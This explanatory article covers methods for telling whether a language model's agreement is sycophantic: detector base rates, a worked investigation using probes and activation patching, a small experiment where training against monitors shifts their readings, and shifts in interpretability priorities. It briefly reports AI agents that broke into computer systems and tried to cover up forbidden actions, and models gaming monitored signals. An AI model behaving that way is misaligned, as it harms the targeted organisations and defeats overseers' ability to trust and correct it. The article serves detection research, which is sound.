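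Nanda and colleagues think constructed model organisms are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't occur elsewhere. They also warn about tests that are easier than the real problem. For example, a lie detector that responds only to statements like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies strategically.

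Natural cases with a known cause would be a better test than planted flaws, but they are rare. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied to English prompts in Russian, and researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training examples. For sycophancy, researchers could collect natural answers that reliably change when the user's view changes, and check whether a method developed on planted flaws identifies them.

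### How often an alarm is right

A detector that passes all these checks can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's agreeing answers are sycophantic, and that a detector gives the right verdict on 80 per cent of the sycophantic answers and 80 per cent of the independent ones. For every 100 agreeing answers, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
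|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophantic** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Independent** | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| **Total** | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or about 31 per cent, are correct. There are so many more independent answers that a fifth of them outnumbers four fifths of the sycophantic ones. In general, if π is the share of answers that are sycophantic, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of independent answers that it wrongly flags, then

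chance that an alarm is correct = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

The alarm is still informative. It triples the chance that an answer is sycophantic, and only 2 of the 74 unflagged answers (about 3 per cent) are sycophantic.

Catching every sycophantic answer would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 36 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 20 to 5 per cent would raise it to 64 per cent. Adding an equally accurate detector with unrelated errors would have the same effect, if investigators acted only when both detectors raised an alarm.

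Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of sycophantic and independent replies. In such a test, 80 per cent of this detector's alarms would be correct, so it could look much more reliable than it would be in use.

### Checking one agreeing answer

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure these two drugs are safe to combine. Is that right?" The model reasons for a few paragraphs and answers "Yes", which is correct. Investigators have the model's weights and the exact transcript, and want to know whether the user's view produced the answer. The results below are invented to show how the evidence would fit together.

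The investigators begin with the reversal test. The model answers "Yes" in 96 of 100 runs when the user says the drugs are safe, and in 72 of 100 when the user says they are unsafe. At least 24 of the 96 "Yes" replies therefore depended on the user's view, and at most 28 did, because the model answered "No" only 28 times when the view was reversed. This puts the chance that the reply in question depended on the user's view between 24/96 and 28/96, or about 25 to 29 per cent. The investigators can conclude that the user's view affects the model's answers to this question. They can't yet tell whether it affected this particular reply, or whether the model was deferring to the user or treating the user's view as evidence.

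Next they read the chain of thought, which discusses how the body processes each drug and never mentions the user's view. A statement such as "the user seems confident, so I'll go along with that" would have been strong evidence of deference, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. If this model mentions such an influence 25 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the hint experiments, the omission lowers the chance that the answer depended on the user only from about 27 to 22 per cent.

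The investigators then apply a probe for deference. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it processes, so they can be recomputed from the transcript long after the conversation. If the probe is as accurate as the 80 per cent detector described above and flags the reply, the chance that the answer depended on the user rises to about 53 per cent. If it doesn't flag the reply, the chance falls to between 6 and 7 per cent. Both figures assume that the probe is equally accurate on replies that don't mention the user's view, which the investigators would need to test. After a flag, they can say that the activations resemble those of answers that depended on the user, but not that the pattern the probe detected had any effect.

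To test for an effect, the investigators replace the outputs of a few heads that seem to carry the user's view with the outputs from the prompt where the user says the drugs are unsafe. Before they start, they write down a prediction that if these heads carry the whole influence, the model should answer "Yes" in about 72 of 100 runs, as it did in the reversal test. It answers "Yes" in 75, compared with 95 when they replace the outputs of matched heads. The swap reproduces 21 points of the 24-point drop seen in the reversal test, so the investigators can conclude that most of the view's influence passes through these heads. But this is again a result about many runs, and the model usually answers "Yes" even with the heads changed.

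Last, the investigators build an attribution graph for the word "Yes" in the original reply. About 70 per cent of the input comes from features for the model's stored information about the drugs, 10 per cent from features for the user's claim, and the rest from errors that the graph can't explain. Much of the support also passes through the written reasoning's statement that there is no known interaction, so the investigators trace that statement too and find a similar split. They can conclude that this reply drew on the model's stored information, with some support from the user's claim. However, the graph treats attention as fixed, so they can't rule out that the user's claim influenced which facts the model attended to.

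Together, these results suggest that the user's view can change the model's answer to this question, mostly through a known group of heads, but that this "Yes" also had substantial support from the model's knowledge. The investigators still can't be certain that the model would have given the same reply to a user who thought the drugs were unsafe. To be more certain, they could trace several of the 28 "No" replies and look for where the computation changed.

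Running the reversal test first also saves work. It needs no access to the model's internals, and most people could have stopped there if it had found no effect. The result also helps check later findings. Here, a graph that showed no influence from the user would be suspect, because the reversal test had already found such an influence.

### When training uses one of the signals

Developers who find a good measure of sycophancy may want to train a model to score lower on it. This training might make the model less sycophantic, or it might lower the score in some other way.

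A small experiment with Qwen2.5-7B tested whether a score based on the text and a measure based on activations would move together. The researcher used school science questions in which the user always stated a wrong answer. One version of the model was rewarded only for correct answers. For another, a second language model judged how much each reply deferred to the user, from 0 to 100, and training used the reward

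r = correct − judge's score / 100

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The internal measure was a persona vector, a direction that represents a character trait. The researcher computed it by averaging the layer 20 activations when the system prompt told the model to please the user, then subtracting the average when the prompt told it to be accurate and honest. Adding twice this vector to the activations raised the judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90, so the direction could affect behaviour. Projecting a reply's average activation onto the vector gives a score for how strongly the reply expresses the trait.

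| Change after training | Judge's score | Persona vector score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewarded for correct answers only** | −3.0 | −0.06 | +3.5 points |
| **Judge's penalty, first run** | −4.4 | +0.29 | +5.0 points |
| **Judge's penalty, second run** | −7.5 | +0.22 | +8.0 points |
| **Judge's and persona vector penalties** | −1.7 | −2.76 | +0.5 points |

After training with the judge's penalty, sycophancy fell as measured by the judge but rose slightly as measured by the persona vector. The rise was about a tenth of the vector score's normal variation between replies. The original model's activations on the new replies showed almost the same rise, so it came from the text rather than from a change in how the trained model processed it.

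The model also answered more questions correctly, even though the user was always wrong, so the judge may have been right, and the model may not have learned to hide its sycophancy. In that case the persona vector was the misleading measure. The researcher had built it from replies to open-ended questions, under prompts that encouraged flattery as well as agreement, so its readings may have reflected some feature of style in the short science answers.

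When the persona vector was added to the penalty, the vector score fell by more than its normal variation between replies, but the judge's score did not change significantly. Lowering the vector score by that normal variation earned as much reward as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0, so training mainly lowered the vector score. About a quarter of the drop in the vector score came from changes in how the model processed the same text, which had not happened when the penalty used only the judge's score.

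The experiment covers one small model and one balance between the penalties, and only the judge's penalty was tested twice. But in work on coding tasks, an internal signal for taking shortcuts rose and fell with the behaviour during training. Still, a low score on a measure is weaker evidence of good behaviour once training rewards it. Developers who want to check for sycophancy afterwards should keep at least one measure out of training, and include the reversal test because it measures the behaviour directly.

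### A change in research priorities

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned to "pragmatic interpretability", working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on concrete tasks.

Their main reason was that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged their progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct an activation. This was easy to measure, but they didn't know how small the error had to be before they could trust the features. They learned more from practical tests, which showed, for example, that sparse autoencoders did no better than simple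 steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

Nanda and colleagues now recommend starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and introducing a more complex method only if these fail. They still value sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and they don't argue that ambitious reverse engineering should stop.

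On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced that it was also turning towards near-term safety work. DeepMind's team emphasised the limits of its earlier research, while Lindsey emphasises a growing need for answers. Investigators need to find out why Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour during training and use, and expects models' written reasoning to become less informative.

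In a reply to DeepMind's announcement, one critic of the change argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can predict how they will be useful. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks is much better than most researchers had feared. Early work on an image model called InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which helped persuade researchers that networks were too tangled to understand. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

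The practical approach helps someone asking why a model agreed, because it tests methods against simple alternatives. But a tool can be useful without giving the right explanation. For example, a monitor might catch most sycophantic replies by detecting apologetic wording and still give the wrong explanation for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that tests of usefulness also need null tests and estimates of uncertainty.

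### Who can run these checks

Probes, interventions, traces and translated activations require access to a model's internals. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, although Henry notes that examining one as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes a lot of computing power. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer for access. When the evaluator METR investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, it couldn't even send prompts to the main model involved.

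As a partial substitute, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same input and examining its activations. This could reveal that a prompt puts pressure on models to agree. It can't establish why the closed model agreed, because the smaller one might reach the same answer in a different way. People outside the company can study only the closed model's replies and whatever reasoning the developer chooses to publish.
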